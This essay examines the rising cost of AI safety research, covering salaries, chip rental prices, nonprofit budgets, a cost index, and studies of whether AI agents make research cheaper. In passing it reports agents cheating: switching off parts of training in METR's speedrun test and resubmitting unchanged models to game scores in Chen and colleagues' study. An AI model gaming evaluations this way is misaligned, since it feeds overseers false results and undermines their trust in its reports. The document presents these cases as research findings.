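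The recruits that METR has described fit both accounts. Hiring a former OpenAI data scientist probably helped safety research. New PhDs might otherwise have joined a company, a university or another safety group. METR's 2026 hires also included a nonprofit founder, whose previous work may have suffered as a result.

If METR had applied its spring 2026 pay increase to all 35 existing staff, at the midpoints of the old and new ranges, it would have spent about $1.6 million more a year, enough for nearly four additional researchers. Donors would have been paying more for the same research if nobody had been about to leave, but the money would be well spent if it kept several people from leaving, because each departure also means months of recruiting and lost experience.

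## Tests of whether AI agents make research cheaper

AI agents can write code, run experiments and analyse results, and an hour of their work usually costs much less than an hour of a person's. If they do enough of the work, a donor's dollar could buy more safety research even as salaries and chip rental prices rise.

The hourly cost doesn't settle the question, because agents often fail and somebody has to check what they produce. Suppose a person would charge h dollars for a task, an agent's attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a person redoes the task whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves money when:

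a + v < p × h

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates p for the company's own research. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

At $150 an hour, a three-hour task costs $450, so an agent with a 46% success rate saves money on average if running and checking each attempt costs less than $207 (46% of $450). An attempt that costs $50 and takes half an hour to check would save $82, or 18%. If checking took 85 minutes, even an agent that cost nothing to run would not save money.

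Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to run models. A Russian account of the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, which is close to the work many outside evaluators do. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better ability alone.

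### The expenditure horizon

METR has proposed a measure of how large a research budget an agent can use as well as a person. It compares what each has to spend to make the same improvement on the same problem, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Agents tend to make easy gains cheaply and then slow down, while people keep making progress as their budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two have made equal progress. If H(x) is the improvement a person makes with x dollars and A(x) is the agent's, the horizon is the budget x* at which:

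A(x*) = H(x*)

Below x* the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is.

METR tested whether AI agents make research cheaper on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To estimate how much human work this took, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

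METR produced the agent curve by letting AI models work on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run had a $10,000 budget for model use and chip time. The agent's results in this table are invented to show how the two curves cross.

| Spending | Person's gain in speed | Agent's gain in speed | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Agent |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | Equal |
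| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.5% | Person |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. The horizons METR actually estimated ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR puts the total human effort behind the speedrun at about $250,000, so the agents were competitive only on far smaller budgets.

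The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people actually have to spend $5,000 to get a 1% gain, the horizon in the table more than doubles, even though the agent is no better.

The speedrun's maintainer thought the project could use about 70% of the agents' ideas, although he described most as parameter tweaking. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. A research group that relied on the scores alone would have paid for some worthless results.

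METR tested agents on making model training faster, not on safety research. That task has an exact score that anyone can check within minutes. No such score exists for whether a model is hiding its intentions, so agents would probably do worse on that kind of problem. But volunteers had already found most of the easy gains in training speed, while a new safety project may have plenty left. The newest model METR tested was Opus 4.8, so the results don't cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

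### People working with agents

The speedrun test also doesn't cover the usual arrangement, in which a person directs an agent and steps in when it gets stuck. METR expects that people who are good at deciding when to use an agent could do better than people or agents working alone, but in some of its earlier work, people did worse with AI than without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how much newer models help. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

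The newer model saved 3.6 hours, worth $540 at $150 an hour. If the newer model cost $540 more to run, the saving would disappear. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps overall. Its task again had a clear numerical target.

Surveys cover a wider range of work but depend on people's impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Their answers may therefore be the most realistic, although their work may also be harder to speed up.

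### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done well on one kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. On each of three to five tests, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

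Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if there was any test it didn't improve. It rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

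Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

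Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a score, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it will partly reflect luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. Chip time was extra. At the H200 rate that Nebius charged from October 2026, the main costs for one alignment failure come to roughly:

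| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use by five agents over 48 hours | 240 agent-hours at $4 | $960 |
| Training runs for 150 methods | 75 GPU-hours at $5.40 | $405 |
| One person's idea, before any testing | Up to 8 hours at $150 | $1,200 |

The agents proposed and tried 150 methods for about the price of one human idea. The table leaves out the cost of the chip time for scoring the methods and of the AI models that checked the agents' code. If each agent kept its chip for the full 48 hours, the chips would cost about $1,300, more than the model use. The largest omission is probably the work of the people who chose, built and validated the tests before the agents could start.

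Chen and colleagues also ran a larger, more expensive search, in which 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, treating all ten failures together. At $4 an hour each, the agents alone would have cost about $8,000, and a model of that size needs much more chip time than the small ones.

Chen and colleagues also had to monitor every run for cheating, which they confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitoring showed that none of the methods they report came from these attempts.

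AI agents make research cheaper on failures that researchers can already measure. Many safety problems have no test yet, because the failure is new or because nobody knows how to score it.

### Designing tests and judging results

Agents could also save money on evaluations if they could design good, cheap tests. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three hours, $100 for their own thinking and $100 for trial runs. Each agent had to build a set of at least 100 questions that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established tests of coding, office work and reasoning. It then ran each finished test on 13 models with a budget of $120, or about $9 per model, while running Claude 5 on SWE-bench Verified alone cost $715.

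The cheap tests were much less accurate. The best one put 75% of pairs of models in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The highest possible score was about 91%, because the established tests disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each new test reproduced the models' actual scores:

Score = 100 × 2Cov(x, y) ÷ [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's result on the new test, y is its result on an established one, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A score of 100 means the two tests agree perfectly. The best agent scored about 23, so its test was little use for estimating a model's capability.

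Zhang and colleagues found that a random sample of 120 questions from public tests, with a fixed number from each source, ranked models nearly as well as tests built by AI agents. Only four of the eight agent-built tests that ran to completion ranked the models better than this sample. The ninth, by Fable 5, used up its budget before it had tested every model. Other tests cut off answers or let a few questions dominate the result. Each agent had only one attempt, so the ranking of the agents is uncertain. Still, the study gives little reason to pay for an agent-designed test when a random sample costs less to build.

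It also gave the agents an easier problem than safety researchers usually have. The agents had existing tests to imitate, whereas a researcher studying a new danger first has to decide what to measure. METR's autumn update on AI capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included that kind of judgement when it tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update replaces METR's older results, whose hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement on some tasks. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

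Agents that can do the engineering for a study may still fail to produce good research. OpenAI's staff consider AI weaker than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A high success rate on separate coding tasks therefore needn't mean a high success rate on whole studies.

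Bad results do more harm when nobody notices them. Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers would then be confident in a safety method that doesn't work. In the formula above, v would appear low because the check was inadequate, and the apparent saving would not be real.

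### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up a whole research organisation comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 people there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

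The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of test results. Zvi, quoting METR's findings, gives an estimated growth rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone.

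METR's estimate supersedes several by Anthropic. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the report was less certain, and METR used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. A later Anthropic document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

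Some larger numbers are poor measures of research productivity. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't translate into the same speed-up for the company.

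Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

There is also some disagreement about how well test results reflect real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal records from OpenAI and Google show much less progress than standard tests. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The same objection applies to METR's Anthropic estimate because it relies on tasks that are easy to score.

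The main difficulty for a donor is that METR's estimate is about speed, not cost. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic would then get more research per dollar only if its costs per researcher rose by less than 70%. The estimate is also for progress in AI capabilities, and safety research may not have sped up by the same amount.

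### The computing bill

Heavy use of agents can be expensive. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of model time a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers. That was 62% more than in September and four times the $600 that ITPro reported. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than the highest base salary METR advertises for a researcher.

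The OpenAI researchers' agents cost far more per hour than Chen and colleagues' did. The average OpenAI researcher had agents working a combined 46 hours or so a day. If that average and the $2,400 median cover roughly the same people, an hour of agent time cost about $50. Chen and colleagues' agents cost only $4 an hour, probably because they spent much of that time waiting for a model to train.

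If a researcher costs an outside group $500,000 a year, including salary and support, the group needs the following gains in output to break even on different amounts of agent use.

| Agent use per working day | Cost per year | Output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10,000 | 1.02 times |
| $400 | $100,000 | 1.2 times |
| $2,400 | $600,000 | 2.2 times |

Moderate use is easy to justify, because a researcher who saves an hour a day on routine coding and analysis gains more than the first row requires. But a group that copied OpenAI's median use at full price would have to more than double its output to justify the cost, and METR's pilot and survey don't show that outside safety researchers could achieve such a gain.

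Agents have not yet reduced the demand for people either. The staff time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their recent work, although agents helped carry them out. Agents may therefore make researchers with good judgement more valuable, which could raise the salaries they ask of nonprofits.

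### Whether companies gain first

AI companies can use their best models before anyone else. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's estimate of the company's acceleration covers a period when its staff had such models. Companies also run their models at cost, while a nonprofit without free credits pays the list price, which may include a profit.

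AI companies can run experiments that outsiders can't. In the second part of their study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours the agent tried over 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A nonprofit that could afford to run the agent still couldn't have done this experiment, because it had no access to the unfinished model.

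The advantage is smaller for ordinary work. Outside groups get better agents within months, and a group with few engineers may gain more from help with basic coding than a company that already has hundreds. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used small open-weight models and one H200 chip per training run. At the prices in the table above, a small nonprofit could repeat the search for about $1,400 per alignment failure, or about $14,000 for all ten, plus the cost of scoring.

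Faster progress at the companies also gives outside researchers more to do. If a company makes two years of progress in one, evaluators have to test twice as much new capability each year. Chen and colleagues expect the most serious failures to be harder to study than the ones their agents corrected, because some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent could try 150 methods cheaply when each took half an hour on one chip. The same search would cost far more if each method needed several runs lasting days, even if the agent's work were free.

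## Nonprofit budgets and a worked cost index

How much a rise in salaries or chip rental prices hurts a nonprofit depends on how it divides its budget. US tax filings, grant lists and fundraising appeals give some idea of how a handful of safety groups divide theirs, though they seldom separate computing from other costs.

Total spending per FTE is the easiest figure to calculate. Forethought drew up two budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE and an expanded one of $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE, which both come to about $318,000 per FTE. This is more than the average salary because it includes overhead and programme expenses. Each additional FTE in the larger budget costs about $324,000, so Forethought doesn't seem to expect growth to make each person cheaper. Because both budgets cover the same year, they can't be used to tell whether prices are rising.

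### People and computing in tax filings

US nonprofits list their spending by type on Form 990, which has no line for computing. The closest is information technology (IT), which can also include laptops and office software. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes the filings, has the figures for three groups that do quite different work.

| Group | Total spending | Pay and benefits | IT | IT per dollar of pay |
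|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasting and policy) | $226,000 | 82% | 2% | 3 cents |
| Redwood Research, 2024 (technical) | $2.92 million | 29% | 9% | 32 cents |
| FAR AI, 2024 (technical) | $8.60 million | 26% | 22% | 85 cents |

FAR AI spent $1.93 million on IT, or about $87,500 for each of its 22 employees. Laptops and office software cost far less than that, so most of the money probably went to computing for research. Pay was a small share of total spending partly because FAR AI does more than research. It passed $1.46 million on to others as grants, ran a shared office in Berkeley for 40 to 50 members, and spent over $1 million on travel and catering. It also paid $973,000 for outside services, some of which may have gone to contract researchers.

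Computing's share of Redwood's spending is harder to judge because Civic Intelligence lists $270,000 for IT but $570,000 for office expenses, a broad heading that might include some computing. IT was 12% of Redwood's spending, excluding the $680,000 it gave in grants.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. Wages made up half of that, excluding benefits and payroll taxes, according to ProPublica's summary of METR's filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The summary doesn't list computing separately, and even a full breakdown would understate METR's model use because AI companies give it free tokens.

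### Grants for computing

The $600,000 computing grant that Epoch AI received in July 2026 came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from that donor back to June 2022, and only this one is labeled for computing. It is less than 3% of the general support that followed in October, but it would rent about 15 H100s for a year at Nebius's October rate, or pay for the earlier comparison of three flagship models on five agent tests about once a week. Epoch AI also ran tests before 2026, which it must have paid for from other grants or run on free credits, so the label doesn't show when its computing costs began to rise.

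Other grants cover more than computing. In 2023 the nonprofit Manifold for Charity gave FAR AI $400,100 for "compute and other expenses" of research on aligning language models, according to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*. That description doesn't show how much was for compute.

Some groups receive chip time instead of money. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lets outside researchers use a cluster of 256 A100 chips for free. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* reports that the cluster supported 63 projects in 2023, and that 70% of the researchers surveyed could not have done their projects at the same scale without it. The Center for AI Safety (2024) counted 77 new papers by researchers using the cluster in the following year.

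If those chips ran continuously, they would provide 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, or about 35,600 for each of the 63 projects. Even at a hypothetical $1 an hour, the average project would have received about $35,600 worth of computing that did not appear in its own budget.

### Comparing one group over time

FAR AI comes closest to having comparable accounts for several years. It became a separate nonprofit in October 2022, and its page *We are committed to transparency* links to its filings for 2022, 2023 and 2024, the last two of which cover full years. Its spending tripled from $2.8 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024. Most of that increase must be due to the organization's growth, since prices could not plausibly rise enough to triple a budget in a year.

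The pay of named employees is more useful. The table compares their pay in the 2024 filing with the figures in LucidoData's *FAR AI INC*, which appear to be for 2023.

| FAR AI employee | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer | $167,857 | $190,914 | +14% |
| Research scientist | $115,705 | $144,055 | +25% |
| Chief executive | $150,056 | $237,894 | +59% |

By contrast, Redwood's chief scientist earned $322,000 in 2023 and $323,000 in 2024, according to LucidoData's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Four people are too few to establish a trend. Some of the rises may also reflect promotions or a first year in which someone worked only part of the time.

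The best-paid person listed in METR's 2024 filing received about $274,000, including benefits and pay from a related organisation. A recruit at the bottom of METR's advertised mid-2026 range would earn more than anyone listed, including the chief executive. But METR had advertised up to $420,000 for engineers in May 2024, so the top of its advertised range was a poor guide to what people earned that year. Some of the people listed may also have joined partway through the year and so received less than a full year's pay.

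METR has no earlier accounts to compare. Its net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equalled its surplus for the year, which suggests that it had only just begun to keep separate accounts. ProPublica charts yearly totals from 2010 to 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups, which spent $6.51 million in 2024. These totals don't separate the effect of higher prices from that of the organization's growth.

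### How to calculate the index

The cost index multiplies each input's share of the first year's budget by the ratio of its new price to its old one, then adds the results:

Cost index = Σ (budget share × new price ÷ old price)

Suppose a group spends 80% of its budget on staff and 20% on computing. Over a year, pay rises 15% and chip rental prices rise 35%.

0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 1.19

The group needs 19% more money to do the same work. If its budget stays the same, it can afford 84% of what it bought before (1 ÷ 1.19). To produce as much research per dollar as before, it would have to get 19% more research from the same amount of staff time and computing.

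The group may also need more computing for each study. If it needs twice as much, the cost of a study changes by a ratio of:

0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 2 × 1.35 = 1.46

This index now includes a change in quantity as well as price. Each study would have to be 46% more valuable to be worth its cost. The additional computing might provide some of that extra value, for example by allowing enough runs to detect a rare behaviour.

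### A policy group and a computing-heavy group

Real budgets also include costs such as rent, travel and legal fees. The next two examples use shares from the tax filings. The policy group divides its budget as the AI Futures Project does, with 82% for staff, 2% for computing and 16% for everything else. The computing-heavy group is based on FAR AI's budget, excluding the grants it passes on. With fees for outside services counted as staff costs and all IT counted as computing, the shares are 45% for staff, 27% for computing and 28% for everything else.

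The best recent figure for pay is the 13% rise in the midpoint of METR's advertised salary range between March and June 2026. The best for chips is the 35% rise in H100 rental prices since January. The 3% rise in other costs is an assumption.

Policy group: 0.82 × 1.13 + 0.02 × 1.35 + 0.16 × 1.03 = 1.12

Computing-heavy group: 0.45 × 1.13 + 0.27 × 1.35 + 0.28 × 1.03 = 1.16

The two results are close, even though the share of the budget spent on computing is more than ten times as large in one group as in the other. H100 rents rose faster than pay, but the computing-heavy group also spends a larger share on other costs, which rose least. The policy group would need a 12% productivity gain to offset its higher costs, and the computing-heavy group would need 16%. A policy researcher who saved one hour of an eight-hour day with an AI assistant could do about 14% more work, enough to offset the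 group's higher costs if the assistant was cheap.

The results spread out when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Policy group | Computing-heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Pay stays flat, as for Redwood's chief scientist | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Pay rises 25%, as for FAR AI's research scientist | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Chip rents rise 160%, as for the H200 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
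| Each study needs twice the chip time | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Computing means tokens, and their price halves | 1.10 | 0.93 |

The policy group's costs depend almost entirely on pay. If its staff accept last year's salaries, its costs hardly rise, and no realistic change in chip rental prices would affect them much. METR's pay may be a poor guide to pay at such a group, since METR competes with AI companies for engineers.

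The computing-heavy group's costs depend mostly on the type and amount of computing it uses. A group that can work on H100s faces a modest increase, while one that needs the H200's extra memory must increase its total budget by 50%. Computing would then make up 47% of its spending, up from 27%, so a further rise in computing costs the following year would have a larger effect on its budget.

The amount of computing is the most uncertain assumption and could affect the result the most. Pay is unlikely to double in a year, but a study of long-running agents can easily need several times as many tokens as the one before it. In the last row, the group's costs fall 7% because tokens are cheaper. If it used six times as many tokens at half the price, its token bill would triple and the cost ratio would be 1.61. Tripling is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how much the cost of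 running record-holding models rises each year.

The index also assumes that a group keeps buying the same things, but a group that finds H200s too expensive may choose a smaller model that fits on an H100. The index then overstates the rise in the group's spending, though a study of the smaller model may be less useful.

### Free credits, research quality and missing accounts

When a group gets free computing, its research is more exposed to price rises than its cash budget suggests. Suppose the computing-heavy group receives as much chip time for free as it buys. While the gift continues, the group's cash costs rise by 16%, as before. If the gift ends and the group replaces it at the new price, its cash costs rise by 53%, as if it had doubled its use of computing, even though its research is the same. MATS lists donated credits separately from cash, which makes this kind of dependence easier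 to see.

Changes in research quality are harder to include because safety research has no standard unit. FAR AI spent $2.96 million on its research programmes in 2024 and published 12 papers, or about $246,000 per paper. But the programmes also supported outside researchers and tested companies' models, and one important paper can be worth more than a dozen minor ones.

METR's risk report from early 2026 is a good example of how a cost index can record higher costs but miss improvements in quality. In its progress report for March to June, METR told donors that access to four companies' internal models and information had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The risk report could therefore have been better value than an earlier one even if it cost several times as much.

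Many of the accounts needed for a proper index are also missing or misleading. According to Civic Intelligence, a filing by Epoch AI's own legal entity shows only $68,048 of programme spending and no officer pay, although Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI millions of dollars. Another organisation presumably held the money and employed the staff for most of that period. METR's progress report covers its research and hiring but contains no spending figures.

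The grants a nonprofit receives in a year are a poor measure of what it spends. Redwood received only $22,100 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but spent $2.92 million. FAR AI took in $24.3 million that year and spent about a third of it. It then secured more than $30 million in new commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Estimating 2024 costs from grants would put Redwood's spending close to zero and FAR AI's at nearly three times the actual figure.

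### The biomedical price index

Medical research has had an official index of this kind for decades. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, uses the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency, updates it every year. According to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index*, the annual change in the biomedical index indicates how much the NIH budget must change to keep its purchasing power.

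NIH distinguishes this index from the GDP price index, which covers all goods and services produced in the United States. The distinction also matters to AI safety donors. If a donor raised the policy group's grant by 3% to match general inflation while the group's costs rose 12%, the grant would buy 8% less than before.

Sekar and Angert (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, used the biomedical index to compare NIH budgets over more than two decades. The budget's purchasing power peaked in 2003, after Congress doubled the budget over five years. It then fell fairly steadily for over a decade and recovered part of the loss from 2016 to 2023. Sekar and Angert estimate that the 2026 budget is still 10.3% below the peak in real terms, so NIH would need about 11.5% more money to buy as much as it did in 2003.

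That comparison measures NIH's purchasing power but not what medical researchers discover. A safety index would have the same limit and would go out of date faster. The H200 in the example above only began shipping in 2024, and the best model to test changes every few months. The index's compilers would have to revise its inputs often and decide each time whether a new chip or model was a more expensive version of the old one or a better product.

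A large funder such as Coefficient Giving could still collect most of the data by asking its grantees to report FTE, GPU-hours, tokens and donated credits each year, and to list what they paid separately. Two years of such reports from the same ten groups would be better evidence of rising costs than all the filings above.

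## Economic models of rising costs and when to give

A cost index takes prices as given, which is reasonable for one small nonprofit. But donors together spend enough to influence some of the prices they pay, particularly researchers' salaries. If more funding mostly raises salaries, donors cause part of the rise in research costs.

### How research funding turns into pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) argues that when the American government spends more on research, much of the new money goes to higher wages. Most research spending is pay, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists, so employers end up competing for the same people. Using survey data on scientists' wages, the paper concludes that the usual estimates of the effect of research funding may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to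 buy 100 units of research really bought 67 to 77.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains the mechanism with one equation:

E = N × w

If all research spending goes to researchers' pay and the number of researchers can't change, a 10% rise in spending raises average pay by 10% and buys no extra research.

Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose 11% as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise. That contrast suggests the spending caused the increases, although Romer calls the data crude.

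How much pay rises when spending increases depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises 1%. If the elasticity is ε and spending doubles, pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 + ε)).

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay when spending doubles | Rise in the number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
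| 3 | 19% | 68% |

Later research on government funding is more encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate that American public research outside defence has returned 140% to 210% since the Second World War. Goolsbee also argued that public funding crowds out private research by raising wages for all researchers, but Huang, Lai and Peretto (2025) note that most recent studies find that public and private research support each other. These findings are compatible with a temporary rise in pay, because Goolsbee's clearest evidence comes from defence over a few years, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens measured long-run effects outside defence.

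Pay is also a smaller part of some safety budgets than of traditional research budgets. In the 1990s American universities spent 5% to 7% of their research money on equipment, according to Romer, while the computing-heavy group in the earlier example spends 27% on computing. Safety donors spend far too little to affect chip rental prices, so the money they give for computing buys more of it. The effect Goolsbee described should therefore be strongest in policy and theory work, where nearly all the money goes to people.

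### Engineers and safety specialists

Donors have almost no influence on the pay of general machine-learning engineers, because AI companies set it. Anthropic needs about $70.7 billion to cover its computing and infrastructure commitments over the next 12 months, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered for technical safety research in 2025 is less than 0.1% of that. If donors doubled their spending on engineers, they could hire roughly twice as many at the going rate, but that rate may rise every year whatever donors do.

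The market is different for researchers with years of experience in a narrow safety topic. There are few of them, and donors fund the salaries of most who work outside AI companies. New funding can therefore raise their pay, at least until more people learn the topic. Ryan Kidd of MATS attributed differences in pay between similar nonprofits mainly to differences in funding, which fits this explanation.

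A large buyer of labour can also hold pay down. Lehr (2024) estimated that a typical company would lose about 23% of its inventors if it cut their pay by 10%, and would have to raise pay by about 4.4% to employ 10% more of them. If the same estimate applied to a group of ten researchers earning $300,000 each, and the group paid everyone equally, hiring an eleventh would add about $445,000 a year to its costs, including raises for the other ten.

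A funder that supports most groups in a specialty faces a similar tradeoff across all of them. It could save money by capping the salaries its grants can pay, but some researchers would then leave for AI companies.

Companies' hiring can hurt other employers as well. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of established firms that recruit researchers partly to protect themselves from competition, found that higher research spending by these firms predicts slower productivity growth in their industry. The link is stronger where the supply of researchers responds less to pay. The study doesn't cover nonprofits, but it suggests company recruitment would do the most damage in specialties with few qualified people.

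### Training more researchers

Training programmes can increase the number of researchers (N) instead of their pay (w). Suppose a field has 100 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and donors add $2 million a year. If nobody new can do the work, pay rises to $220,000 and the field still has 100 researchers. If donors instead spend $1 million on training five more researchers and $1 million on their salaries, the field has 105 researchers and pay stays at $200,000.

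The example only works if the five people would not have entered the field anyway. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) describes a Congressional Budget Office paper with a similar problem. One of the paper's two methods values federal research funding by how much it increases the number and education of researchers. A donor could judge a fellowship the same way, but would need to know what its fellows would have done without it.

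Training also takes time and occupies experienced researchers as mentors, so a field may produce less research in the first year of a large training programme. Recruiting abroad can be faster. According to Romer, the number of US citizens earning American doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 8,000 a year in 1986 to 10,000 in 1995, while the number of foreigners earning them doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

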